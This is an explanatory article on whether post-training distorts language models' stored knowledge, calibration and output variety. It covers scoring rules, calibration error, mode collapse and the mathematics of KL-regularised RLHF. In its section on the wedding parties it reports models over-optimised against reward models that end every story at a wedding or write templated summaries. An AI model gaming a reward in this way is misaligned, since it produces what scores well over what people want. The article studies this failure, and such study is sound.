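# Does tuning distort a language model's picture of the world? The evidence on knowledge, prediction, calibration and variety

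## What do pretraining and tuning do, and what would count as a distorted picture of the world?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build one in two phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict text from the web, books and code, producing a base model. In post-training, developers train the base model further to behave as a useful assistant, which makes it a tuned model. ChatGPT and its competitors are all tuned models, and most people who use AI have never seen a base model at work.

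Researchers disagree about whether tuning harms what pretraining built. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, suspected that tuning leaves a model "flattened" and less able to imitate people who are unlike a helpful assistant, though they called this impression subjective and set out to test it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that the tuned versions of six models answered more exam questions correctly than the base versions but were worse at estimating how likely their answers were to be right. "Distortion" could mean either of these problems or a loss of stored facts, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another.

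### Next-token prediction and log loss

Before a model processes text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again.

Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, says that models are usually pretrained on 5 to 50 trillion tokens of text or more. He illustrates the result with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 completed it with George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, much as a page of such facts might. Tülu 3, a tuned version of the same model, named Bush in a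 full sentence and added the dates of his two terms.

Pretraining adjusts the network to lower its log loss. At each position, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, 2.30 for a probability of 0.1, and infinite for a probability of zero. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss per token. A model that always spread its probability evenly over eight tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 8.

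Log loss belongs to a family that statisticians call proper scoring rules. A scoring rule takes a forecast and an outcome and returns a penalty. In the definition that Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) give in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, a rule S is proper if, for a forecaster who believes the distribution Q, no other announcement P has a lower expected penalty:

S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P

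It is strictly proper if every other announcement does worse. (Some texts, including *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), flip the sign so that higher scores are better.) Log loss is strictly proper, and so is the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and an outcome coded 0 or 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) illustrates this with an event that has a 70% chance. The penalties are as follows.

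| Reported probability | Expected log loss | Expected Brier score | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.632 | 0.220 | 70% |
| 0.70 | 0.611 | 0.210 | 70% |
| 0.90 | 0.765 | 0.250 | 70% |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 0.294 | 70% |

Both rules give the lowest score to the truthful report, and log loss rises steeply as the report approaches certainty. Accuracy is the same for any report above one half, because all such reports lead to the same guess. A forecaster graded only on accuracy therefore loses nothing by claiming 99%.

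Pretraining scores a model against text, which is a record of the world with mistakes in it, so "honest" probabilities reflect that record, including its mistakes. If three in ten pages give an outdated figure for something, the model gets the lowest loss by putting 30% on the outdated figure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that large training corpora contain factual errors and that base models may reproduce them. The guarantee also applies only to the ideal forecast. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so it matters which rule a study reports.

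### The signal behind each kind of tuning

Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), uses the same log loss as pretraining but on different text. Developers collect prompts and good answers, and train the model to predict each token of the answer given the prompt. According to Lambert, the 2022 InstructGPT recipe used about 10,000 instruction examples, and Tülu 3 used about a million two years later. Since the loss is still a proper scoring rule, instruction tuning still favours truthful probabilities, but with respect to a far smaller and more uniform body of writing. If the demonstrations are all confident in tone, predicting a confident tone lowers the loss.

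Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the text with a grade. People, or nowadays often other models, compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. From these choices developers train a second network, the reward model r, so that the probability of one answer beating another is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The language model then writes answers of its own, and training pushes it towards those with a high predicted reward. The full objective is

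average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen reference copy, and the KL penalty measures how far the probabilities of the first have moved from those of the second. The factor β sets how much that movement costs. Nothing in the reward term asks for truthful probabilities, and by itself it is highest when all the probability sits on the best-scoring answer, which is one way in which tuning can sharpen probabilities. The penalty pulls in the other direction. However, the reference copy is usually the model as it stood after instruction tuning, so the penalty protects the base model's probabilities only to the extent that instruction tuning had left them alone.

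Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same sort of comparison and dispenses with the reward model. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, its loss is

−log σ( β log[π(w)/π_ref(w)] − β log[π(l)/π_ref(l)] )

Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model. The loss depends only on this relative change, so it can fall even when both answers lose probability, as long as the rejected one loses more.

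Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human preference with an automatic check, such as whether the final number in a mathematics problem matches the known answer or whether a program passes its tests. This removes the risk that the model learns to score well with a flawed reward model. It doesn't teach the model how confident to be, however, because a lucky guess earns the same reward as a well-founded answer.

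In practice, developers apply these methods in sequence. The Allen Institute for AI built the reasoning version of its Olmo 3 model with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, as Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olmo 3*. Lambert (2026) reports in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that by 2026 developers were training many specialist models and merging them into one. He also reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that, between early 2024 and late 2026, pretraining's share of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing power fell from 67% to 7%, while the share used for post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 55%. Findings of distortion, or of its absence, in the lightly tuned models of 2022 and 2023 may therefore not apply to current ones.

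### Stored, assigned and said

A model's "picture of the world" can mean the facts and representations stored inside the network, the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, or the answers it produces when asked. Suppose a city has 412,000 people. Before developers tune it, a base model given the words "The city's population is about" assigns a probability of 60% to 400,000, 30% to 300,000 and 10% to everything else. A simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity also identifies 400,000 as the right figure.

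Suppose the split becomes 95%, 4% and 1%. The classifier works as well as before, and a user who asks will still most likely read "about 400,000". Only the assigned probabilities have changed, and someone would notice only by inspecting them or asking the same question many times.

Alternatively, the tuned model might answer the question by recommending the latest census, or give its figure and add that it is almost certain. When it is given the original words to continue, however, the split is still 60, 30 and 10. Tuning must have changed some probabilities, because everything a model says comes from its token probabilities, but it has not changed the balance between the rival figures.

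A change in storage alone is harder to picture. Tuning could preserve this one completion, perhaps because the question appears in the tuning data, and still damage the model's internal representation of the city. The model would then give the same answer with the same confidence, but be worse at working out the city's density or its rank among its neighbours.

There is decent evidence that these levels differ. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) defined knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which a scoring method ranks the correct one higher. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. They then ranked the answers using either signals from the model's token probabilities or a linear classifier trained on its internal activity. The classifier did better in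 all three models, by 40% on average, with gaps ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

The classifier was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions, an advantage the token probabilities lacked, and this may explain part of the gap. More importantly for the question of tuning, all three models were tuned, and the study didn't compare them with their base versions. It shows that a model can store more than it expresses, but not whether tuning is the reason.

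The difference between the probabilities a model assigns and the answers it generates also matters when designing a test. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) compared token probabilities, read directly from a model, with the model's answers when prompted for judgements about the same sentences. It concluded that the prompted answers are not a substitute for the direct measurements.

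### Calibration and how to measure it

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Kalai and colleagues use the statistician Philip Dawid's example of a weather forecaster. If the forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days with a forecast 70% chance of rain, and the same holds for every other probability. Likewise, a well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it gives an answer with 70% confidence.

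The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. If a model gives 90% confidence to each of 100 answers and 75 are right, all the answers fall into one bin and the ECE is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15.

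The Brier score for the same 100 answers is 0.21. Each of the 75 right answers contributes (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and each of the 25 wrong ones contributes 0.81. If the model had stated 75% for every answer, the score would have been 0.1875. The difference, 0.0225, is the square of the calibration gap and is the part of the score that better calibration could remove. The remaining 0.1875 arises because the model gave its right and wrong answers the same confidence.

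ECE doesn't measure that second part. A model that gives 75% to everything has an ECE of zero here, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* illustrates this weakness with a forecaster who always predicts the base rate. Some studies therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A model can do well on AUROC and badly on ECE, or the reverse.

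ECE also depends on where the bins lie, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out. Suppose 50 of the 100 answers had a confidence of 0.85 and were all correct, while the other 50 had a confidence of 0.95 and were correct half the time. With five equal bins, all the answers fall in the same bin and the ECE is 0.15. With ten, the two groups fall in separate bins and the ECE is 0.30. Small differences in ECE between papers are therefore weak evidence of a difference in calibration.

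Researchers can measure a model's confidence in several ways. For a multiple-choice question, they usually use the probability the model gives to the answer letter. They can also show the model an answer and measure the probability that it calls the answer true, or ask it to state a percentage, which is called verbalised confidence. Confidence in free-form answers is harder to measure because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sample many answers, group them by meaning and take the largest group's share as the model's confidence. These methods measure different quantities, so tuning could distort one without distorting the others.

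### What a fair comparison needs

Comparing a base model with a tuned one shows the effect of tuning only if little else differs. The tuned model must have been trained from that same base model, which rules out some popular systems. Ettinger and colleagues note, for instance, that the base model for Qwen 3 32B is not public. Sampling settings must also match. A program samples from the model's own probabilities at a "temperature" of 1, but always picks the most likely token at 0, which makes any model look monotonous.

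The problem of the prompt is harder to solve. Milička and colleagues gave models the first 500 words of existing texts to continue. Base models continued them, but tuned models tended to treat the passage as a task, summarising it or answering questions in it, until the researchers added an instruction to continue in the same style. The instruction kept the experiment from measuring this misunderstanding, but it also meant that the two kinds of model received different prompts.

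Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues dealt with this by testing three conditions: the base model, the tuned model with the base model's plain prompt, and the tuned model with its usual chat format. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the ECE on multiple-choice questions was 0.066, 0.118 and 0.167 respectively. Nearly half of the rise came with the chat format, so comparing only the first and last conditions would have overstated the effect of the training. In the Qwen and Gemma models, the format accounted for a quarter of the rise or less, so the same correction can't be applied to every model.

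A change in formatting can look like a loss of ability. When the Olmo 3 team put special chat markers into data for a late stage of base training, the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49 to 0. The model had started to include the markers in its answers, and the score fell mainly because the scoring software could no longer find the answers. When the team used ordinary text for the same chat layout, the score was 46.

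Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, help to identify which step caused a distortion. Comparing only the models before and after a pipeline of SFT, DPO and RLVR cannot isolate the effect of each step. Olmo is valuable here because its developers release a model after every stage. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) uses the earlier OLMo 2 family in this way, but the developers had made the larger base models by merging several training runs, so the study had to follow one run as a representative of the rest.

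The hardest condition to meet is that the base model has not already been trained on the kind of data used in tuning. Many developers now end pretraining with a "midtraining" stage on selected data. For Olmo 3, this stage covered 100 billion tokens, of which 1.1% came from the instruction data for Tülu 3 and another 5% from Flan, an older instruction collection. It also included step-by-step reasoning traces, some generated by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. In a trial by Ettinger and colleagues, including the instruction data and traces raised the base model's average test score from 48.8 to 50.7 and its mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7.

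AI-written text also enters pretraining data in other ways. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes using more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic pretraining text, most of it rephrased web pages. DeepSeek added no synthetic data when pretraining R1's base model, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that some web pages in the training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. Milička and colleagues value OpenAI's old davinci-002 because its training data predates the spread of AI-written text, and they compare it to the steel that scientists salvage from before the first nuclear tests.

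A base model that has already been trained on assistant-like text resembles its tuned versions more closely, so comparing them will probably understate what tuning does. On question-answering tests, the comparison might instead overstate it, because the assistant-like text raises the base model's score and makes any later decline look larger. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes models trained from scratch only on instructions and answers. These models beat standard pretraining on tests of free-form response quality, but they have no base version in the older sense, so the comparison can't be made.

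## What first suggested that tuning narrows a model, and why would it?

The worry that tuning narrows a model took hold in 2022, when OpenAI sold access to both base and tuned versions of GPT-3 and anyone with an account could compare them. The pseudonymous writer janus had generated a lot of fiction with the base model davinci, and noticed that the tuned model text-davinci-002 kept producing the same few answers. Janus called this mode collapse, a term from research on image generators, some of which produce only a handful of different pictures.

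### What janus observed

In the best-known example, janus asked text-davinci-002 whether bugs are real, and it tended to reply that there was no one answer and that each individual had to decide. Sampling again at temperature 1 gave close variants of the same reply, and the model gave many tokens a probability above 99%. Janus then rewrote part of the reply and let the model continue from there at temperature 0. It usually returned to much the same ending, once word for word. Janus called these endings attractors and found nothing like them in the base model, even at low temperatures.

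Another user reran the question and calculated the probabilities. The evasive reply had a probability of about 36%, and plain statements that bugs are real made up most of the rest. With an added request to answer clearly and concisely, the probability of a plain answer was more than 95%. A 36% chance is still high for such an odd reply, but much lower than janus's examples suggested.

Random numbers make a better test because the correct probabilities are clearer. When janus asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with 42 slightly more likely than the rest. Text-davinci-002 gave 97 a much higher probability than other numbers. Across many versions of the prompt, its most likely number received between 10% and 70% of the probability. People also choose random numbers unevenly, so a model that predicts human text shouldn't give every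 number the same probability. Janus therefore tried prompts in which someone reports the roll of a fair die, and text-davinci-002 still gave the outcomes unequal probabilities, as if the die were loaded.

Much of the evenness returned when janus presented the request as a session with a Python interpreter. With that prompt, text-davinci-002 gave a flatter spread of probabilities than davinci did. Tuning had therefore changed the contexts in which the model spread its probability, but had not removed its ability to do so.

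Gwern, another pseudonymous writer on AI, proposed that tuning narrows a model's predictions by removing its uncertainty about who is writing. A base model has to infer from the prompt what sort of author it is continuing, and its uncertainty spreads out its predictions. After tuning, the author is always the assistant, so the only randomness left is the kind that doesn't depend on the author, such as the output of a Python function. This fits the interpreter result well, but it doesn't explain why an assistant reporting a die roll should favour one face.

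Many people asked janus whether tuning had just lowered the model's effective temperature. If so, sampling at a higher temperature should have restored the variety. At 1.4 little changed, and at 1.9 the text became nonsense, though the parts that made sense still followed the old pattern. The tuned and base models' rankings of favourite numbers also looked unrelated, so tuning had not just exaggerated the base model's preferences.

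### The correction

Janus and nearly everyone else who discussed the narrowing blamed it on RLHF. OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, its family of instruction-following models, described training with RLHF, and OpenAI's documentation listed text-davinci-002 as an InstructGPT model. RLHF also seemed a plausible cause in theory, because pretraining favours well-calibrated uncertainty while reinforcement learning often makes a model's output less random.

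The attribution was wrong. OpenAI had mentioned in a side note that the models it sold used a "similar but slightly different" method, which its documentation explained in late November 2022. OpenAI had made text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model-written answers that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Janus published a correction and apologised for helping to spread the mistake. The next model, text-davinci-003, did use reinforcement learning against a reward model. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* draws the same distinction between the two models.

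The correction doesn't entirely rule out RLHF as a cause. Jan Leike of OpenAI said that the rated samples came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. If some of those earlier models had been through RLHF, supervised tuning on their samples might have passed on its effects. Text-davinci-002 was also compared with davinci, though it probably descended from a newer base model, code-davinci-002. Janus found that the two base models gave similar random numbers, so this mismatch matters less for the random-number example than for the others.

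### The wedding parties

A better example of collapse under reinforcement learning comes from an accident at OpenAI, which Paul Christiano, one of the originators of RLHF, described to janus. His team had trained a GPT model for too long against a reward model that scored text for positive sentiment. The model then ended every story it was given to continue with a wedding party. The plot usually got there in a reasonable way, but at least once the model ended the story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

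The likely reason is that the reward model measured sentiment poorly and rated weddings as positive with more confidence than other happy events, so a wedding was the highest-scoring continuation of any story. A reward for meeting the user's request would not have a single best answer, because different requests call for different answers.

OpenAI's 2020 work on learning to summarise from human feedback includes a similar case. A model that the researchers had deliberately over-optimised wrote its summaries to a single template, with misspellings such as "postponees". In both cases, training continued well past the point where a developer would normally stop. They show that reward training can collapse a model, but they are poor evidence of how much collapse ordinary RLHF causes.

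### Does RLHF narrow a model more than supervised tuning?

In early 2023, researchers at Conjecture, the AI safety company where janus had done the original work, argued that it does not. They compared code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 by next-token entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy is zero if one token gets all the probability and about 4.6 if 101 numbers share it equally.

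On janus's first random-number prompt, the RLHF model did not concentrate its probability on 97. Across four such prompts, two of them new, the researchers found that the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy. On a further prompt the base model had the lowest entropy, but text-davinci-002 rarely answered that prompt with a number, which weakens the comparison. OpenAI's interface also showed only the most likely tokens, so the researchers could only bound the entropies.

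They also revisited a story that janus had tried, about a lawyer who represents Google's chatbot LaMDA. Text-davinci-002 had kept ending it by having the narrator leave. They gave the story to the untuned davinci at a temperature of 0.3, and someone also left in six of ten completions. Three of the others got stuck in repetition. A low temperature narrows any model's output, but the result shows that a repeated ending need not come from tuning.

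They argued on theoretical grounds that RLHF's KL penalty limits how far entropy can fall below the reference model's, whereas ordinary supervised tuning usually has no such penalty. After OpenAI reported that post-training had damaged GPT-4's calibration, they accepted this as a case of RLHF lowering entropy. They still thought the phenomenon was less clear-cut than people assumed, and they knew of no strong argument that RLHF causes more of it than fine-tuning does.

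Gwern replied that the researchers might be measuring the wrong thing. A model could vary its wording at every step and still end every story at a wedding, so the entropy of each token might look normal even if the stories were alike. He compared this to a grandmaster playing a mediocre opponent, who has many good moves at each turn but wins whichever he picks. He suggested measuring entropy over longer passages, or comparing whole texts by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The researchers answered that they had tried embeddings but found large distances between completions that were plainly similar.

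Gwern was right about the measure, and the wedding parties show why it matters. His evidence that text-davinci-003 was the narrower model was much weaker, because it came only from his own use. In a few hours of writing Japanese verse, for example, he found that text-davinci-002 varied its topics and forms while text-davinci-003 produced greeting-card sentiment. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) later followed two lines of models through the same three stages and found that one lost most of its variety at supervised tuning and the other at DPO. There may therefore be no general answer to which kind of tuning narrows a model more.

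### The ideal result of RLHF

The theory is stronger than the early evidence. Without a KL penalty, the model with the highest average reward always gives the top-scoring answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this holds even if the reward matches human preferences perfectly and training explores the alternatives well. Any probability on the second-best answer would lower the average.

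A reward model also scores one answer at a time, so the score doesn't depend on how often the language model gives that answer. A joke gets the same score even if the model has told it a thousand times. Likewise, a single reply of "four" doesn't show whether a simulated die is fair, so the reward can't favor a fair die over a biased one.

Some narrowing is intentional, though. If a model assigns an 80% probability to a claim, developers want it to tell every user who asks that the claim is "probably" true, rather than tell eight in ten "yes" and the other two "no". This distribution of answers is narrower and more useful.

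Adding the KL penalty changes the best possible model completely. With penalty weight β and reference model π_ref, it becomes

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where y is an answer, r(y) is its reward, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a version of it. Rearranging the formula expresses the reward in terms of π*:

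r(y) = β log π*(y) − β log π_ref(y) + β log Z

Substituting this into the RLHF objective makes the π_ref terms cancel:

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The term β log Z doesn't depend on the model being trained. The other term is never positive and is zero only if π equals π*, so π* is the optimum.

Suppose the reference model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. At β = 0.5, the factors exp(r/β) are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Multiplying each probability by its factor gives 3.69, 0.82 and 0.20, and dividing these by their total gives new probabilities of 0.78, 0.17 and 0.04. The table repeats the calculation for other weights. Its last column is one divided by the sum of the squared probabilities, which is the number of equally likely answers that would give the same chance of two samples matching.

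| Penalty weight β | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.996 | 0.004 | under 0.001 | 1.0 |

At β = 0.1, the penalty still applies and training has gone exactly as intended, yet the model almost never gives two of its three answers. The penalty reduces the collapse but does not rule it out, contrary to the argument that RLHF's penalty should protect a model's variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point, attributing the pressure towards collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty opposes but does not remove.

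The ratio between two answers shows why the effect is so abrupt:

π*(A)/π*(B) = [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] · exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

Equal steps in reward therefore multiply the odds by equal factors, as *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) emphasises. With a penalty weight β of 0.001, the paper's example of a low value, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Few reward models are accurate enough for a difference of 0.01 to mean anything, so a model can settle on one answer because of what is essentially noise. The formula depends only on r/β, the reward divided by the penalty weight, so values of β from different projects aren't comparable unless the rewards are on the same scale.

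If A and B have equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and their ratio doesn't change. If all three answers in the example had earned the same reward, the optimum would have been 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at every value of β. Ties are common under RLVR, where a correct answer typically earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If A and B are correct and C is wrong, a weak penalty gives about 0.625, 0.375 and 0, so A and B are still in the ratio of five to three.

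GX-Chen and colleagues also count this as a cause of collapse. When correct answers earn equal rewards, reward training doesn't make a rare one more likely relative to the others, and lowering β doesn't help. Their complaint is fair if the goal is an even spread over all correct answers, but tuning hasn't distorted what pretraining built, because the spread was already uneven. The ideal tuned model loses variety among acceptable answers only if those answers earn unequal rewards.

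Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the tuned model is the posterior. If the evidence only rules out swear words, for example, texts without them keep their old probabilities relative to one another. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adopts the same reading and notes that the update is modest when the penalty is strong. On this view a tuned model's probabilities are coherent, but they estimate which text would come next if it had to score well, rather than which text comes next.

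The same reasoning applies to the invented city of 412,000 people, for which the base model put 60% on a population of 400,000 and 30% on 300,000. If raters don't know the population and score both figures equally, ideal RLHF leaves the odds at two to one. If they prefer the larger figure because it sounds more impressive, the odds rise for a reason unrelated to the city's actual population.

### Training that misses the ideal

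The formula describes the point training is heading towards, but real training stops early and works from samples, so a real model may be some distance from that point. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, adding an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance. Korbak and colleagues also concede that their account doesn't explain why reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL distance in Anthropic's RLHF experiments.

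One problem is that the objective penalizes lost variety only slightly. Suppose a model has found the ideal distribution and then drops answers that make up half of its probability, keeping the rest in proportion. Its KL distance from the ideal is then log 2, or 0.69, so the objective falls by 0.69β, which is about 0.0007 at β = 0.001. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, cutting the error rate by a tenth of a percentage point would more than make up for that loss. So a network can score higher on the objective by concentrating on familiar solutions, if doing so makes it slightly more reliable.

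The standard update rule can also favor one of two equally rewarded answers. Suppose a simple model has one adjustable score per answer, and answers A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.8, so A and B are both 0.2 better than average. The standard gradient multiplies this advantage by the answer's current probability, which raises A's score by 0.10 and B's by only 0.06 for each unit of step size. A therefore becomes more likely relative to B, though both earn the same reward. A KL penalty would eventually restore the original ratio if training ran to the optimum, but a weak penalty acts slowly. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* also attributes the problem partly to the update rule, and proposes one that provides only a finite amount of reinforcement.

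*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this sort of failure in very small models, which choose each token based only on the one before it. In all eight randomly generated base models, training on right-or-wrong rewards brought the share of valid outputs close to 100%, but entropy fell towards zero and the models moved further from the ideal distribution. Models of the same kind could have come much closer to the ideal, but the closest by one measure produced valid outputs only 43% of the time on average. Large language models are far more flexible, so the trade-off between validity and variety may be less severe for them.

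Experiments with a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, suggest that how well a large penalty works depends on the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tried penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.3. In a meal-planning task, the model trained with the largest weight had a diversity score of 0.93, close to its starting score of 0.91, and solved 83% of problems within eight attempts. In a mathematics task, the same weight preserved more variety than retraining the model on its earlier solutions, but the model solved only 21% of problems, compared with 82% with retraining.

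### Typicality bias

Reward differences needn't reflect differences in quality. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that human raters prefer familiar text, and that this preference alone would narrow a model. They draw on psychological findings that people tend to like what they have met before and to judge easily processed statements as truer and better. As a measure of familiarity they use the probability that a base model gives to the text. The reward then becomes

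r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. (The full version has a further term for each prompt, which cancels out.) Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum, and using the fact that exp((α/β) log π_ref) equals π_ref raised to the power α/β, gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

If several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all, so only the power changes their relative probabilities. With α = β, the exponent is 2. The probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing by their total gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The effective number of answers falls from 2.6 to exactly 2. A stronger bias or a weaker penalty would reduce it further, and in the limit only the base model's most probable answer would remain.

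This explains what the equal-reward case leaves open. Jokes about coffee may all be equally good, but raters who slightly prefer the familiar ones will consistently rate those higher. Collecting more ratings doesn't remove this bias, because even a perfectly trained reward model would reproduce it.

*Verbalized Sampling* provides evidence that raters have this bias, using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer that was more probable under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer's chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference in probability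 went from one standard deviation below its average to one above. With all 28,283 pairs and a statistical adjustment for correctness, the estimates fell to between 0.46 and 0.49.

The researchers also took 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets and checked how often five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability. *Verbalized Sampling* reports agreement between 51.6% and 61.7%, compared with 50% by chance. This is weaker support because the lowest figure is within sampling error of chance, GPT-4 rather than people made the choices in one dataset, and the pairs weren't matched for quality. Preferred answers may be more probable just because they are better written.

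That alternative also applies to HelpSteer, though less strongly. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and if clearer writing is also more predictable, some of the measured α is a preference for quality. The mathematics wouldn't change, since an answer that scores higher for clarity still gains probability, but the preference would be harder to call a bias.

The researchers also estimated α from the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. Among answers of 100 tokens, a difference of 1 in the average is a difference of 100 in the total, so an α of 0.57 per token becomes 0.0057 for the whole answer. With β = 0.1, the exponent would be about 1.06, not 6.7. The evidence supports the direction of the effect much better than its size, which will depend on the length of the answers and the scale of the rewards.

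Typicality bias can't explain everything janus saw, either. Raising probabilities to a power keeps them in the same order, so it would make a base model's most likely number more dominant but wouldn't replace 42 with 97. It also closely resembles lowering the temperature, yet raising the temperature in janus's experiments didn't undo the change. Text-davinci-002 hadn't been through RLHF, so the theory need not apply to it, but something besides sharpening clearly changed that model's answers.

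### Supervised tuning and the spread of its data

Supervised tuning uses the same log loss as pretraining, so a successful run reproduces the spread of answers in its data. If human demonstrators gave the three answers in proportions of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the ideal model would give them in the same proportions, and its effective number of answers would be 1.5. This is about the same as under RLHF with β = 0.5, and someone who saw only the final model couldn't tell which method had narrowed it.

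The demonstrators' answers are likely to vary little, because a company hires a limited group of people, gives them all the same guidelines and asks them to write in the voice of one assistant. Each prompt may also come with only one answer. If the data contains a single request for a random number and the demonstrator wrote 97, the loss on that example is lowest when the model gives 97 all its probability. More demonstrations of the same request would show how much the answers vary, but developers rarely collect them.

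Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, worked out when limited data narrows a model. They measure variety by the chance that two independent answers coincide, which is the sum of the squared probabilities. If p is the true distribution and b is the average error in the fitted probabilities, the expected excess over the true chance of a repeat is

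variance + ‖b‖² + 2 p·b

The variance term measures how much models trained on different samples differ. Neither it nor the squared error can be negative, so both can only increase repetition. The last term can be positive or negative. It is negative if the model starts out giving too little probability to the common answers, and it can then outweigh the other two, leaving the model more varied than its data.

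They also proved that a model's chance of a repeat can't differ from the true chance by more than the square root of the KL distance from the true distribution to the model. If that distance is 0.01, the two chances differ by at most 0.1. Lowering the log loss towards its minimum therefore also brings the model's variety towards the true level. In their experiments, three of four already tuned models repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as human survey respondents, and further supervised tuning on the survey answers brought all four close to the human level.

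Supervised tuning thus does not inherently narrow a model, but developers can easily use narrow data. Text-davinci-002, for example, was trained partly on answers that had earned the top rating. Suppose a model produces the three answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and labellers give top marks to 80% of the As, 40% of the Bs and 10% of the Cs. The proportions among the top-rated answers are then 0.74, 0.22 and 0.04. The filter has multiplied each probability by an acceptance rate, just as RLHF multiplies it by exp(r/β), and supervised tuning then trains the model to match the result. If the developers sample from the new model and filter again, the proportions become 0.86, 0.13 and 0.01.

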